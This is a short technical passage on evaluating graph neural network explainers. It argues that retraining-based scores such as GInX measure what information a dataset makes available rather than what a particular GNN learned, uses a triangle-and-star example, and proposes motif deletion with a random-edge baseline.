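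Besides taking computing time, retraining means that the tester no longer studies the original model. Suppose every graph in one class contains both a triangle and a star, no other graph contains either, and the GNN relies only on the triangle. A faithful explainer highlights the triangle. Once the triangles are removed, the retrained GNN can learn to use the star, so accuracy recovers and the faithful explainer gets a low score. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can keep accuracy up in this way until the last of them is removed. The GInX score therefore measures what information in the data a GNN *could* use, so it is better suited to checking a dataset's supposed ground truth than to checking what one particular GNN has learned.

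The procedure needs real graphs with ranked edges, so it doesn't apply directly to a synthesised graph. A tester could adapt it by finding copies of the shown pattern in real graphs and deleting them. In the example with triangles and stars, deleting the triangles would make accuracy fall sharply before retraining and recover afterwards, while deleting the stars would make little difference at either stage. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen edges would show how much of the initial fall came merely from damaging the graphs.
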